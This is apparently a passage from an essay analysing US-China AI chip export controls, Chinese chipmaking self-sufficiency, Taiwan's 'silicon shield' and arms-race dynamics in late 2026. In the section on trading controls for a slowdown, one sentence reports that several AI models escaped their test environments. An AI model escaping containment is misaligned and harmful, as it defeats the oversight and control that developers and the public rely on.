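*China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes the unwritten bargain on which the truce came to depend: Washington refrains from new technology restrictions while China keeps critical minerals flowing. Each side can punish the other for breaking the bargain, and both are trying to escape that vulnerability. The Pentagon has taken a large stake in a Californian rare-earth mine and agreed to buy its output for ten years. According to Phenomenal World, however, new production is likely to take time, and China is better prepared for a long contest over supply chains.

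China maintains the threat of its export controls by suspending them for fixed periods instead of repealing them. When a suspension expires, the controls return without any new decision, so Washington has to give Beijing a reason to extend the suspension. Repeated extensions can make such a threat less credible. In 2025 ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* warned that Washington's own 90-day pauses in tariff increases were losing their credibility as leverage.

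In July 2026, the United States again tried to build leverage before a summit by introducing new technology curbs and tariffs. Analysts consulted for *Will Donald Trump’s China squeeze for summit leverage actually work?* (Yang, 2026) thought the pressure might only sour the meeting.

### The November 2026 rule

The earlier controls let Chinese companies rent American chips in data centres outside China. On 16 November 2026, days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department released an interim final rule, which takes effect while the public can still comment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main parts:

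- An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of compute (roughly 750 H100s) to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Linked data centres count as one.
- Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".
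- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence, unless they go to qualifying companies with headquarters in the United States.
- The rule formally ends most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

Stan adds that Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States, and can use overseas compute for systems that recommend content.

The rule is a form of denial against China, since it specifies no change in Chinese conduct that would lead Washington to lift it. It is also a compellent threat against data-centre operators, with a clear demand and a deadline. Operators are easier to coerce than China because their business depends on buying more American chips. The Institute for Progress forecast, according to The Straits Times, that rentals abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another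 7%. Losing both sources entirely would cut that compute by almost two-fifths.

The rule gave Beijing contradictory evidence about American resolve. Washington had tightened its controls just before a summit and at some risk to the truce. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that normally writes export controls, stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this one. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before. This could mean that senior officials firmly backed the rule, or that the department enforcing it did not. A week later, after Trump lobbied for his return, Nvidia reinstated Huang, who had resigned during the Megaspeed scandal. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told The Straits Times that this was a huge victory for the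 Chinese, because it showed that Trump believed in selling them technology whatever others in Washington wanted.

China's foreign ministry promised "necessary measures", but on 24 November Beijing extended its expiring suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing kept a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American move went further. Xi also has reason to want calm before a leadership congress in 2027, so China's restraint is weak evidence that American pressure worked.

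The suspension and other parts of the truce now end on 10 January, more than five weeks before existing data centres must have their licences. Beijing will therefore have to decide on another extension before it can see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

### What strict enforcement could achieve

Rhodium Group compared two policies that Washington might follow. Under a transactional policy, Chinese companies would rent American compute through large American cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, Washington would restrict rentals, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Rhodium then varied how successfully China expands its own chip production. The table shows the resulting ratio of the stock of AI compute in the United States to the compute available to Chinese firms.

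| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

In 2027, export policy would affect China's compute more than Chinese chip production would. China would have about 14% as much compute as the United States under the transactional policy and 8% under strict enforcement. By 2030, Chinese production would matter at least as much as policy. Under strict enforcement, rapid growth in that production would raise China's compute from 6% to 20% of the US level.

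Both policies depend on stopping China from getting around the controls. That will be difficult, because restricted Nvidia chips have already ended up in China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that these chips draw more than 1.5 gigawatts in total. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, as fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives keep Washington from committing to either. China would then keep building its own industry, and the United States would not get the full benefit of either denying China chips or keeping it dependent on American ones.

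The best Chinese AI models were only months behind in 2026, so a larger gap in compute does not lead directly to a longer lead in AI. But the chip analyst Dylan Patel, quoted by ICLE, expects most of the economic and military benefit to come from running models at scale, which takes a lot of chips.

Renting compute to Chinese customers through American companies would preserve more leverage than selling them H200s, because Washington can cut off rented compute in a crisis but cannot recall chips that have been sold. Rentals would also let Washington see more of what those customers were doing. The threat to cut off access would deter little, however, if China expected to lose it anyway.

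### The case against tight controls

Critics argue that tight controls trade a temporary advantage for a permanent competitor. If AI becomes transformative within two or three years, a shortage of chips could hold China back when it matters most. But if that takes a decade, China will have time to build its own chip industry, and the controls will have given Chinese chipmakers a captive market at the expense of American chipmakers. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* accepts that the controls bought time, but argues that they also prompted China to develop a separate technology ecosystem beyond Western influence.

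Scarcity has also made Chinese engineers more efficient. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a chip with deliberately slow connections to other chips, and programmed 20 of the 132 processing units on each one to manage communication between chips. Engineers can keep using such methods to get more out of each chip when supplies improve.

Rhodium's figures can support the critics, although Rhodium does not use them this way. If strict enforcement causes Chinese production to grow quickly, while a transactional policy keeps it growing slowly, the American lead in 2030 is fivefold under either policy. Strict enforcement would then give the United States a larger lead for a few years, but the country would end the decade with less revenue, less information about Chinese AI and less to threaten China with.

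Tight controls also do harm outside AI. They invite China to retaliate by restricting the supply of minerals that American weapons need. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, estimates that a complete break with the Chinese economy would cost more than $1 trillion in lost American sales over ten years, and recommends selective limits instead. Controls also weaken assurance. If Chinese leaders conclude that the United States means to keep them behind however they behave, they have less reason to trust any later promise of restraint and more reason to fear an American breakthrough.

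Phenomenal World goes further, arguing that either DeepSeek succeeded without restricted American chips, so China does not need them, or it obtained them illegally, so the controls do not work. Either way, the controls failed to stop Chinese progress, but they may still have slowed it. DeepSeek's founder said that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on chip shipments were.

The critics' case depends heavily on the assumption that selling chips to China would slow its own industry, an assumption there is good reason to doubt. The Carnegie Endowment points out that China's drive for self-reliance began long before the American chip controls. The Chinese government has also signalled that it will make customers keep using Huawei chips and let foreign ones fill the gaps. If Chinese production grows quickly whatever Washington does, the relevant comparison for 2030 is threefold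 against fivefold, which favours strict enforcement.

Controls on chipmaking tools have worked better than their critics acknowledge. ICLE reports that they held SMIC's 7-nanometre output to tens of thousands of wafers a month, instead of the hundreds of thousands the company had planned. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the total computing power of Huawei's chips to fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even on very generous assumptions about Huawei's chip production.

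Because tools are so important, the technology writer Ben Thompson would instead tighten controls on them and sell China finished chips, which would slow its search for substitutes and keep it dependent. A more cautious proposal from AI Frontiers would let the quality of exported chips rise only as China's own chips improve, so that the American advantage stays fixed. Quantity would still matter. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that sales up to the legal cap would make China's total processing power in 2026 more than three and a half times what it would otherwise have been. Beijing could also undo either plan by refusing to buy the chips, as it did in 2025.

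AI progressed so quickly in 2026 that denying China chips for a few years now looks more valuable than it did when many of these arguments first appeared. This strengthens the case for using controls to weaken China, but it doesn't make them a better deterrent.

### Trading controls for a slowdown

The United States could also use the controls to obtain an agreement with China. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued that China's progress made collaboration the rational choice for the United States. By autumn 2026, after several models escaped their test environments, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development of frontier AI. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) then proposed that the United States offer China a mutual slowdown, and be ready to throttle China's AI development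 through trade restrictions if it refuses. They think China will reject any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place.

This is compellence. In the earlier formula, S is now the harm throttling would do to China, and G is what China would give up by slowing down.

The threat is fairly believable. Washington still has a lot to withhold, including H200s, chip rentals inside the United States and chipmaking tools. Unlike nuclear retaliation, carrying out the threat would also benefit Washington, since controls weaken China even if they fail to change its policy. But China can also threaten to cut off minerals. That threat worked in October 2025 but did not prevent the November 2026 rule, and two cases are little basis for predicting what would happen next time.

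The promise of relief is harder to believe than the threat. A government that benefits from weakening China has a motive to carry out the threat, but also to keep the controls after China has slowed down. According to Rhodium, many supporters of tight controls argue that the United States can afford to pace its own development only if China slows in parallel. These supporters might welcome an agreement and still want the controls as insurance. Yet if Goldstein and Salib are right about what China will accept, relief would have to be generous enough to let China catch up, which the controls exist to prevent.

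Putting the threat into law could make China less likely to cooperate. Suppose that an act of Congress raised the chance of throttling after a Chinese refusal from 80% to 95%, but also raised the chance that the restrictions would apply despite Chinese cooperation from 10% to 60%. With S at 30 and G at 12, cooperation would now save China only 10.5, which is less than G, so it would refuse. This is a real risk because Congress can be slow to lift sanctions. In 1974 it tied normal trade with the Soviet Union to free emigration. Russia had largely allowed emigration since the early 1990s, but Congress kept Russia under the law until 2012. An act that specified the conditions for relief as precisely as the conditions for punishment would reduce this problem.

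Washington could also grant relief in stages, with each shipment or rental contract depending on continued compliance. Because chips become obsolete quickly, China would want every new generation, and Washington could renew its threat each time. But relief that Washington can withdraw would keep China dependent on American suppliers, and Beijing has spent years trying to end that dependence.

China's promise may be no easier to trust. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* judges that Beijing has little willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considers a sweeping slowdown unlikely but sees room for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. A narrower deal would need less trust on both sides. If China had to give up only 5 instead of 12, the same threat would work if cooperation reduced the chance of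 throttling by more than 17 percentage points, compared with 40 for the larger deal.

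## Domestic chip industries as a source of deterrence

A state that makes its own chips is less vulnerable to a rival's export controls. Domestic technology can also deter rivals by making a state either independent or indispensable. An independent state can keep up a threat through a long crisis because nobody can cut off its supplies. A state is indispensable if other countries depend on it too much to let it be attacked. China is spending heavily to become independent, while Taiwan has long relied on being indispensable.

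Independence is largely a question of how long a state could hold out. Suppose a country makes a fraction f of some input at home and has stockpiled s months' worth of its total needs. If imports stop, it can keep production at the normal level for

s/(1 − f) months.

If imports of an input stopped, a stock equal to six months' use would last six months if the country made none of the input itself, a year if it made half of what it used, and five years if it made 90%. A rival could wait six months for the country to give way, but it could hardly wait five years.

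Each input needs its own calculation, because the scarcest one limits total output. A factory that buys 90% of its parts at home would still stop without imports if the other 10% includes a lens that no domestic firm can make.

### What China can make for itself

China is most independent in chip design. Huawei designs its own phone and AI processors, and has had to do so without the leading American design software because it is on a US trade blacklist. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) note that the company has shipped several generations of chips designed with domestic tools. They found only one set of basic circuit blocks on the Kirin, whereas TSMC's comparable process offers designers a choice between compact and fast ones. They attribute this partly to the limits of Chinese design software.

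SMIC made Huawei's Kirin 9030 with its most advanced process, N+3. N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6 process, and it does so without EUV machines. But N6 is several generations old, and the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips is about twice as dense. The gap in efficiency is wider. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more work than the Kirin's fastest core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5. Part of that difference comes from Huawei's design and part from SMIC's process.

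SMIC's yields are much less certain, because the company keeps them secret. Asia Times relayed older estimates of below 50% for 7-nanometre chips and 30–40% for a planned 5-nanometre process. Wccftech relayed a rumour of 60–70% at 5 nanometres, but doubted it. TechInsights, quoted by Tom's Hardware, expected SMIC's N+3 process to have "significant yield challenges". These reports don't establish SMIC's yields in late 2026.

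Huawei's design choices give a better clue to the yield. According to Epoch AI, the company's main AI chip of 2025 combined two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC reportedly made many of these pieces. The 2026 version, which depends much more on SMIC, uses two pieces of about 400 square millimetres. Smaller pieces are less likely to contain a flaw. If fatal flaws occur at random, averaging one per five square centimetres, 26% of the larger pieces would work and 45% of the smaller ones, so the same area of silicon would give 70% more usable material. The switch to smaller pieces suggests that flaws were costly enough to affect the chip's design, though it does not reveal the yield.

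Demand for SMIC's advanced production exceeds supply. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) call this shortage a more immediate constraint than design. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC has licensed its two latest processes to another Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong, at the government's direction. This spreads the knowledge beyond SMIC, so sanctions on SMIC alone would do less damage.

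Lithography is a harder problem. SMIC's best machines come from ASML and use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. These "immersion" machines can print 28-nanometre chips with one exposure and 7-nanometre chips with repeated exposures. In July 2026, ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) relayed a report that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing immersion machines, with the first due at Chinese chipmakers that year. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had forecast that China would not make them on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s.

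That forecast could still prove right. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts the Chinese target at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. China also has a prototype EUV machine, which had made no chips by August. In October a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that the light source is three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines use 250 watts or more, and a weaker source exposes fewer wafers an hour.

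The Chinese toolmaker Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment claims to source more than 90% of the key components in its chipmaking systems domestically, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). This figure is weak evidence of independence unless one knows what the other components are and who sells them. Independence also depends on materials, and Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the photoresist (a light-sensitive chemical) that immersion machines need, as James (2026) reports in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

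China's memory industry is strong in ordinary chips but weak in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI needs most. CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, took in $17.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about seven times as much as a year earlier. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), in the state-owned Global Times, attributes the growth to higher output and yields, but also to high prices during a shortage. Epoch AI judges Chinese HBM, which limits Huawei's output, to be two generations behind.

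Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year, about 240,000 with Chinese HBM and 750,000 with slower memory that China can also produce. The other 510,000, about a third, depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its total computing output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

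**Software** is the last obstacle. Developers use Nvidia's CUDA to program its chips, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Export controls give Chinese developers a reason to use CANN heavily and report its faults, and Epoch AI thinks it could improve quickly if they do.

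A complete cut-off would affect these inputs at very different speeds.

| Input | Likely effect if foreign supplies stopped |
|---|---|
| Design software | Little for Huawei, which already manages without the leading American tools |
| Immersion lithography machines | Existing ones would run until they needed parts that China could not make; expansion would slow sharply |
| Photoresist | Shortages within months, because China makes little and it deteriorates in storage |
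| HBM | Fewer high-end AI chips once the stockpile ran out |
| Nvidia's chips and software | Installed systems would keep working but would gradually become obsolete |

### What self-sufficiency costs

Huawei's newest AI chip is far slower than Nvidia's B300, but it is cheaper. Epoch AI assumes that it costs about $20,000, half as much as the B300. At those prices, the B300 would do 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips would offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth matters more than arithmetic for some parts of running a trained model. Nvidia also has better software, which widens the real gap beyond these figures.

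Self-sufficiency therefore hampers China much more in training frontier models than in most other uses of chips. Ahmad and Wagner argue that domestic chips can matter strategically if they are good enough for phones, networks, security work and running AI models, even if they never match TSMC's. Many weapons can also use older chips. Without foreign supplies, China could probably keep much of its economy and armed forces running if it solved the problem of materials. Self-sufficiency would be more useful for sustaining a long blockade of Taiwan than for making threats based on having the world's best AI.

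SMIC is already well protected against the loss of foreign customers. China provided 90.8% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). But domestic sales do not protect a chipmaker from losing access to chemicals it has to buy abroad.

### Chips that someone else could switch off

A government may also prefer domestic chips because it distrusts foreign ones. A chip has billions of transistors, and some of them could let its maker or the maker's government read data or disable the device. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security risks in the H20. American lawmakers had recently proposed requiring exported AI chips to report their location, which made the suspicion easier to believe. Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors, but it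 could not easily prove this.

Remote shut-off functions exist elsewhere in the industry. McKinney's *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that ASML can disable its EUV machines remotely. A supplier can also cut off a friendly country. Dev's *Deterrence in the New AI Age* recounts how Elon Musk reportedly ordered SpaceX to cut Ukraine's access to Starlink satellite internet during a counteroffensive in September 2022. Ukrainian drones lost contact, and artillery units struggled to aim.

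Weapons that depend on foreign chips could all fail at once. Suppose foreign chips would make an army's drones twice as effective as domestic chips would, but there is a 10% chance that the supplier would disable all the drones in a war.

| Chips in the drones | Strength if the foreign chips work (90%) | Strength if they do not (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All foreign | 2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Half foreign, half domestic | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
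| All domestic | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Foreign chips give an army the strongest force on average, but a hidden switch in them might leave it helpless in a war. A cautious government could reasonably accept weaker drones with domestic chips to avoid that risk, even without proof that such a switch exists.

Like a cyber weapon, a hidden switch deters nobody while it stays secret, and customers would look for other suppliers once they knew about it.

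### The United States and India

The United States is trying to make more of its advanced chips at home. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to help companies build and expand domestic factories. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, the largest American-owned maker of advanced processors. Intel is now selling laptop processors made with its 18A process. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that the N+3 process of China's SMIC is 38% less dense than the compact version of 18A, so the United States has a domestic manufacturer well ahead of China's best. But Nvidia relies on TSMC for its leading AI chips. When TSMC's Arizona plant produced its first wafers of Nvidia's Blackwell processors in October 2025, the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

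The United States does not need to make everything itself, because many of its suppliers are allies whose factories China could not easily reach. Dutch lithography machines, for example, are a safer import for the United States than for China. Taiwanese chips are an exception, since China could blockade the island. American dependence on Chinese minerals is a separate weakness that new chip plants would not fix.

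India has much less of the chip supply chain. According to Dev, it has about 20% of the world's chip design workforce, but most of its new plants are foreign-led and only assemble and package chips. Investment under the government's semiconductor programme has reached $9.6 billion. India imports over 90% of its silicon wafers, speciality chemicals and similar materials, and spends only 0.64% of its GDP on research and development, compared with about 4.9% in South Korea.

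Dev concludes that India cannot yet deter by threatening to withhold technology, because it does not control a step that others need. Closing its market to foreign technology firms would eliminate Indian jobs. Dev therefore recommends denial, which here means making India harder to disrupt. India could combine parts from several foreign suppliers with Indian-designed processors such as SHAKTI, and run small AI models directly on drones and other equipment. These models can run on 28- or 65-nanometre chips, for which India does not depend entirely on TSMC, and would keep working if someone cut the link to a distant data centre.

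These measures give India some protection without self-sufficiency. Several suppliers are safer than one, unless they all answer to the same government or buy from the same factory. Buying from two American chip designers would not protect India against a blockade of Taiwan if both used TSMC.

### Taiwan's silicon shield

In 2024 Taiwan made 60% of the world's semiconductors and 90% of the most advanced ones, according to Simov (2025), in *The Silicon Shield Erosion*. The "silicon shield" is the claim that this protects the island from invasion. Domino Theory divides the argument into China's fear for its own chip supply and the likelihood that others would defend theirs. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

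1. China needs Taiwan's chips.
2. An invasion would stop the supply.
3. The loss would matter enough to Beijing to affect its decision.
4. The United States and other countries also need the chips, and Beijing believes they might fight to protect them.

The first premise was stronger in 2020, when Chinese factories made only 6% of the chips used in China, according to *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021). China still buys many Taiwanese chips, but its own production has grown, and American export controls have already cut it off from most of the advanced AI processors that TSMC makes.

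The second is likely in the short run, because chip plants need foreign parts, skilled staff and steady power, but it is less certain over a decade. Some Chinese commentators regard the plants as a prize. McKinney quotes Chen Wenling, a prominent Chinese economist, who called in 2022 for China to seize TSMC.

The fourth premise rests on a comparison with Kuwait, whose oil helped bring an American-led coalition to its defence after Iraq invaded in 1990. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and oil wells are easier to restore than chip plants. Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells, and crews put the fires out within a year. Rebuilding TSMC's plants would take much longer, so a country that badly needed Taiwanese chips might oppose a war over the island because the fighting could destroy the plants.

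### Threatening to destroy the plants

McKinney and Harris's "Broken Nest" proposes that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invades, so that China could not gain from capturing them. They think China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened, and that an American threat of war is dangerous and increasingly hard to believe.

Threatening to destroy Taiwan's chip industry is deterrence by punishment, and it has the weakness that Schelling saw in nuclear retaliation. Once an invasion had begun, carrying out the threat would not stop it, and Taiwan's leaders might prefer to save the island's most valuable industry. McKinney and Harris therefore suggest an automatic mechanism that would carry out the threat once an invasion was confirmed. The United States would help by preparing to evacuate Taiwan's chip engineers and by organising a ban on chip exports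 to China. Taiwan could also threaten SMIC's Shanghai plant with missiles.

They cite Sweden, which threatened during the Second World War to wreck its iron mines if Germany invaded. Germany did not invade, but it could also buy Swedish ore for most of the war, so trade as well as the threat gave it a reason to leave Sweden alone.

In a 2024 article, McKinney calls the idea "dark forest" deterrence, after a novel by Liu Cixin in which humanity holds off alien invaders by threatening to reveal the location of both worlds to hostile civilisations, which would destroy them both. Taiwan's threat would also harm both sides. McKinney prefers a newer version that relies on ASML's ability to shut down EUV machines remotely. This could disable all the machines almost at once without explosives, and would be less likely to be triggered by accident. Involving ASML and the Dutch government would also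 make the threat more believable, since they would have less to lose than Taiwan.

Shutting down the chipmaking machines remotely requires a working connection. Fifteen undersea cables link Taiwan to the internet, and China might cut them before invading. McKinney recommends better satellite links. The machines could instead be set to stop if they no longer received a regular signal, but then an earthquake that broke the cables might halt production in peacetime. Whatever the trigger, China could still put pressure on Taiwan without setting it off, because a blockade or the seizure of a small outlying island might not count as an invasion.

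### How much would the chips weigh?

The most common objection is that China's motives are political, since Beijing wanted to rule Taiwan long before the island made chips. McKinney replies that chips still matter. China has refrained from invading for 75 years because it expected to lose more than it would gain, and the fate of the chip plants can affect that balance.

A simple calculation shows when it would. Let V be the value to Beijing of controlling Taiwan for political reasons, and W the expected cost of the war apart from its effect on chips. Let P be what China would gain from working plants, L what it would lose if the supply stopped, and u the chance that the plants would be usable. Invasion looks worthwhile to Beijing if

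V − W + uP − (1 − u)L > 0.

The next table sets W at 90. It compares an even chance that the plants survive with a threat so believable that Beijing sees no chance they will survive. The numbers are illustrative.

| Situation | Expected gain without the threat (u = 50%) | With the threat (u = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| China depends on Taiwan's chips (V = 100, P = 20, L = 20) | 10 | −10 |
| China makes most of its own (V = 100, P = 5, L = 5) | 10 | 5 |
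| China has lost access and cannot replace the chips (V = 100, P = 40, L = 5) | 27.5 | 5 |
| China depends on the chips but wants Taiwan more (V = 130, P = 20, L = 20) | 40 | 20 |

The threat prevents an invasion only in the first row, where China depends on Taiwan and the decision is close. It would not stop a leader willing to accept almost any loss. McKinney and Harris accept this limit and say that none of their proposed punishments would be enough alone. They would combine them with guerrilla resistance, sanctions, and the prospect that Japan, South Korea and Australia might acquire nuclear weapons. That last step would carry large risks of its own. They also want Washington to promise not to support formal independence for Taiwan. In the calculation, this promise would help if it made Beijing more content to wait.

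Another objection is that carrying out the threat would harm Taiwan most. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that destroying TSMC would deprive Taiwan's forces of chips for missiles, and favors an embargo on chip sales to China instead. Taiwan could stockpile chips for its weapons, so the military loss need not be severe. The economic loss would be severe, and it would fall on people who had already lost the war. An embargo would avoid that harm and still raise L, but it would leave the plants standing, so China could still hope to use them eventually.

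Some Taiwanese and American experts have said nobody needs to destroy the plants, because China could not run them without parts from ASML and other foreign suppliers. McKinney answers that Chinese engineers would eventually find a solution. Evidence from 2026 partly supports both views. China has started making immersion machines sooner than many people expected, but its EUV technology still looks years away from commercial use. Captured EUV machines would probably be of little use at first but might become more useful in the 2030s.

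Allies may also value the plants more than Taiwan itself. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, objected in 2023 that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney replies that an invasion would do enormous economic damage anyway, and that Flournoy's argument implies that countries would buy advanced chips from occupied Taiwan. If Beijing expected them to do that, it would have less reason to fear sanctions. Talk of American plans to blow up TSMC has also caused resentment in Taiwan, which Chinese-linked sources have encouraged by omitting that the proposal applies only after an invasion.

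### Moving production abroad

TSMC said in April 2025 that about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips would be in Arizona once it completed its planned plants there. If that share applied to all the most advanced chips, and other companies' output stayed the same, Taiwan's share of world production would fall from 90% to 63%, and losing the island would still be a disaster for the industry. Taiwanese officials have called it impossible to move 40% of the island's chip capacity to the United States.

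The change might matter more in Washington than these figures suggest. The Arizona plants could not meet all the needs of TSMC's North American customers, who provide about three-quarters of its revenue, but they could supply the American armed forces and the most urgent civilian uses. Beijing might then conclude that the United States had less reason to fight for Taiwan.

It could also draw the opposite conclusion, because a country with its own supply can better withstand a war over Taiwan and can support the destruction of TSMC's plants with less harm to itself. Production in Arizona would not help China, because Washington would be very unlikely to let TSMC sell advanced chips there after an invasion. Moving plants abroad therefore weakens the argument that others must defend Taiwan for its chips, but it may strengthen the threat to deny those chips to China.

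### When dependence ends

A country that does not depend on foreign chips is harder to coerce, but it also has one less reason to avoid war. If China no longer needed Taiwan's chips, an invasion or an embargo would do it less harm. McKinney points out that export controls hasten this change. Each further restriction the United States imposes in peacetime leaves China with less to lose in a war.

Export controls could also be dangerous if China failed to find substitutes, because Taiwan's chip plants would then look more valuable. When the United States and its partners cut off most of Japan's oil in 1941, Japan went to war and seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies rather than give up its conquests in China. The comparison is imperfect because oilfields are easier to capture and run than chip plants, and China has far more alternatives than Japan did. But it does show that dependence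 on trade restrains a state only while the state expects that trade to continue.

China's progress in chipmaking gives it a reason to delay any invasion of Taiwan. If its industry will be better able to survive a supply cut-off in 2032 than in 2027, a later invasion would do China less economic harm. The deterrent effect of Taiwan's chip industry may therefore be strongest now and weaken each year. The United States probably could not reverse this by selling China more chips, since the Chinese government steers buyers towards domestic ones anyway.

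Much of China's remaining dependence is on countries other than Taiwan. It needs photoresist, HBM and the best lithography machines, which come mainly from Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Even if China no longer needed TSMC, those governments could badly damage its economy after an invasion by withholding these goods. But the threat would deter Beijing only if it believed that they would accept the lost sales and Chinese retaliation. Taiwan can do little to guarantee that, but it has more control over its own defences. The truck-mounted anti-ship missiles and sea mines that McKinney and Harris also recommend would threaten an invasion fleet regardless of how many chips China made itself.

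## How the competition turns into an arms race

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and their response may leave the first state no safer than before. If the United States builds a huge data centre to defend itself against Chinese cyberattacks, Chinese officials see that it could also be used to attack China, so they have reason to build one too. Few military preparations are as clearly defensive as sea mines and anti-ship missiles on Taiwan, which threaten a Chinese fleet only if it comes within range and do not endanger Shanghai.

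The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that the dilemma is worst under two conditions. The first is that attacking is easier than defending, so two frightened states cannot both feel secure. The second is that states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, so a peaceful state cannot show its intentions by what it buys. AI clearly meets the second condition. Whether it meets the first is unsettled, because a model that finds software flaws helps both intruders and the engineers who fix the flaws.

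Rivals also judge a technology by the country that owns it. Kot (2025) argues in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* that civilian and military uses are harder to tell apart where firms answer to the state and civilian and military industries overlap. From the 1990s, the United States approved exports to civilian users in China and refused those that would directly strengthen the Chinese military. As Xi Jinping drew industry and the military closer together, American officials found that distinction harder to maintain, and the October 2022 controls applied to the whole country. Officials said the target was China's military, but a chip industry expert told the New York Times that five years earlier he would have called such rules an act of war. Both governments could sincerely believe they were only responding to the other. Kot cautions that this is a single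 case, but Chinese officials have the same difficulty separating civilian from military uses when American AI companies work for the Pentagon.

A state in this position has to choose between threats and reassurance, and either can backfire. In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis explained that threats can deter a rival that wants to expand, while concessions encourage it, as Britain's did with Hitler in 1938. But a rival that arms out of fear takes threats as proof that it was right to be afraid, and arms further. The right policy therefore depends on the rival's aims, which the state is unsure about.

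Suppose firmness would avert a loss of 40 if the rival is expansionist, but would set off a spiral with a loss of 10 if the rival is merely afraid. Firmness is the better choice once the chance of an expansionist rival exceeds 20%. If two frightened states each put that chance at 30%, both would choose firmness and set off the spiral. Each might then take the other's firmness as evidence that its 30% estimate was too low.

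### When a build-up settles and when it runs away

The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson described such spirals with two equations. In *Arms and Insecurity*, published in 1960 after his death, x and y are the armaments of two countries, and

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h.

The left side of each equation is the rate at which one country's stock of arms grows. The coefficients a and b measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. Richardson called m and n "fatigue", the restraint that comes from the cost of a country's own arms. The constants g and h are grievances, which would make a country arm even if its rival had no weapons. A negative g or h would represent goodwill.

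The build-up settles if mn is greater than ab and grows without limit if it is smaller. If the second country adds one unit of arms, the first wants a/m more units, and the second responds to those by wanting ab/mn more. When ab/mn is below 1, each round of reactions is smaller than the last. The table sets both grievances at 10.

| Reactions (a and b) | Restraint (m and n) | ab | mn | What happens |
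|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | Both countries settle at 50 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.16 | Starting from 50, both reach about 308 after ten years and 1,008 after twenty |
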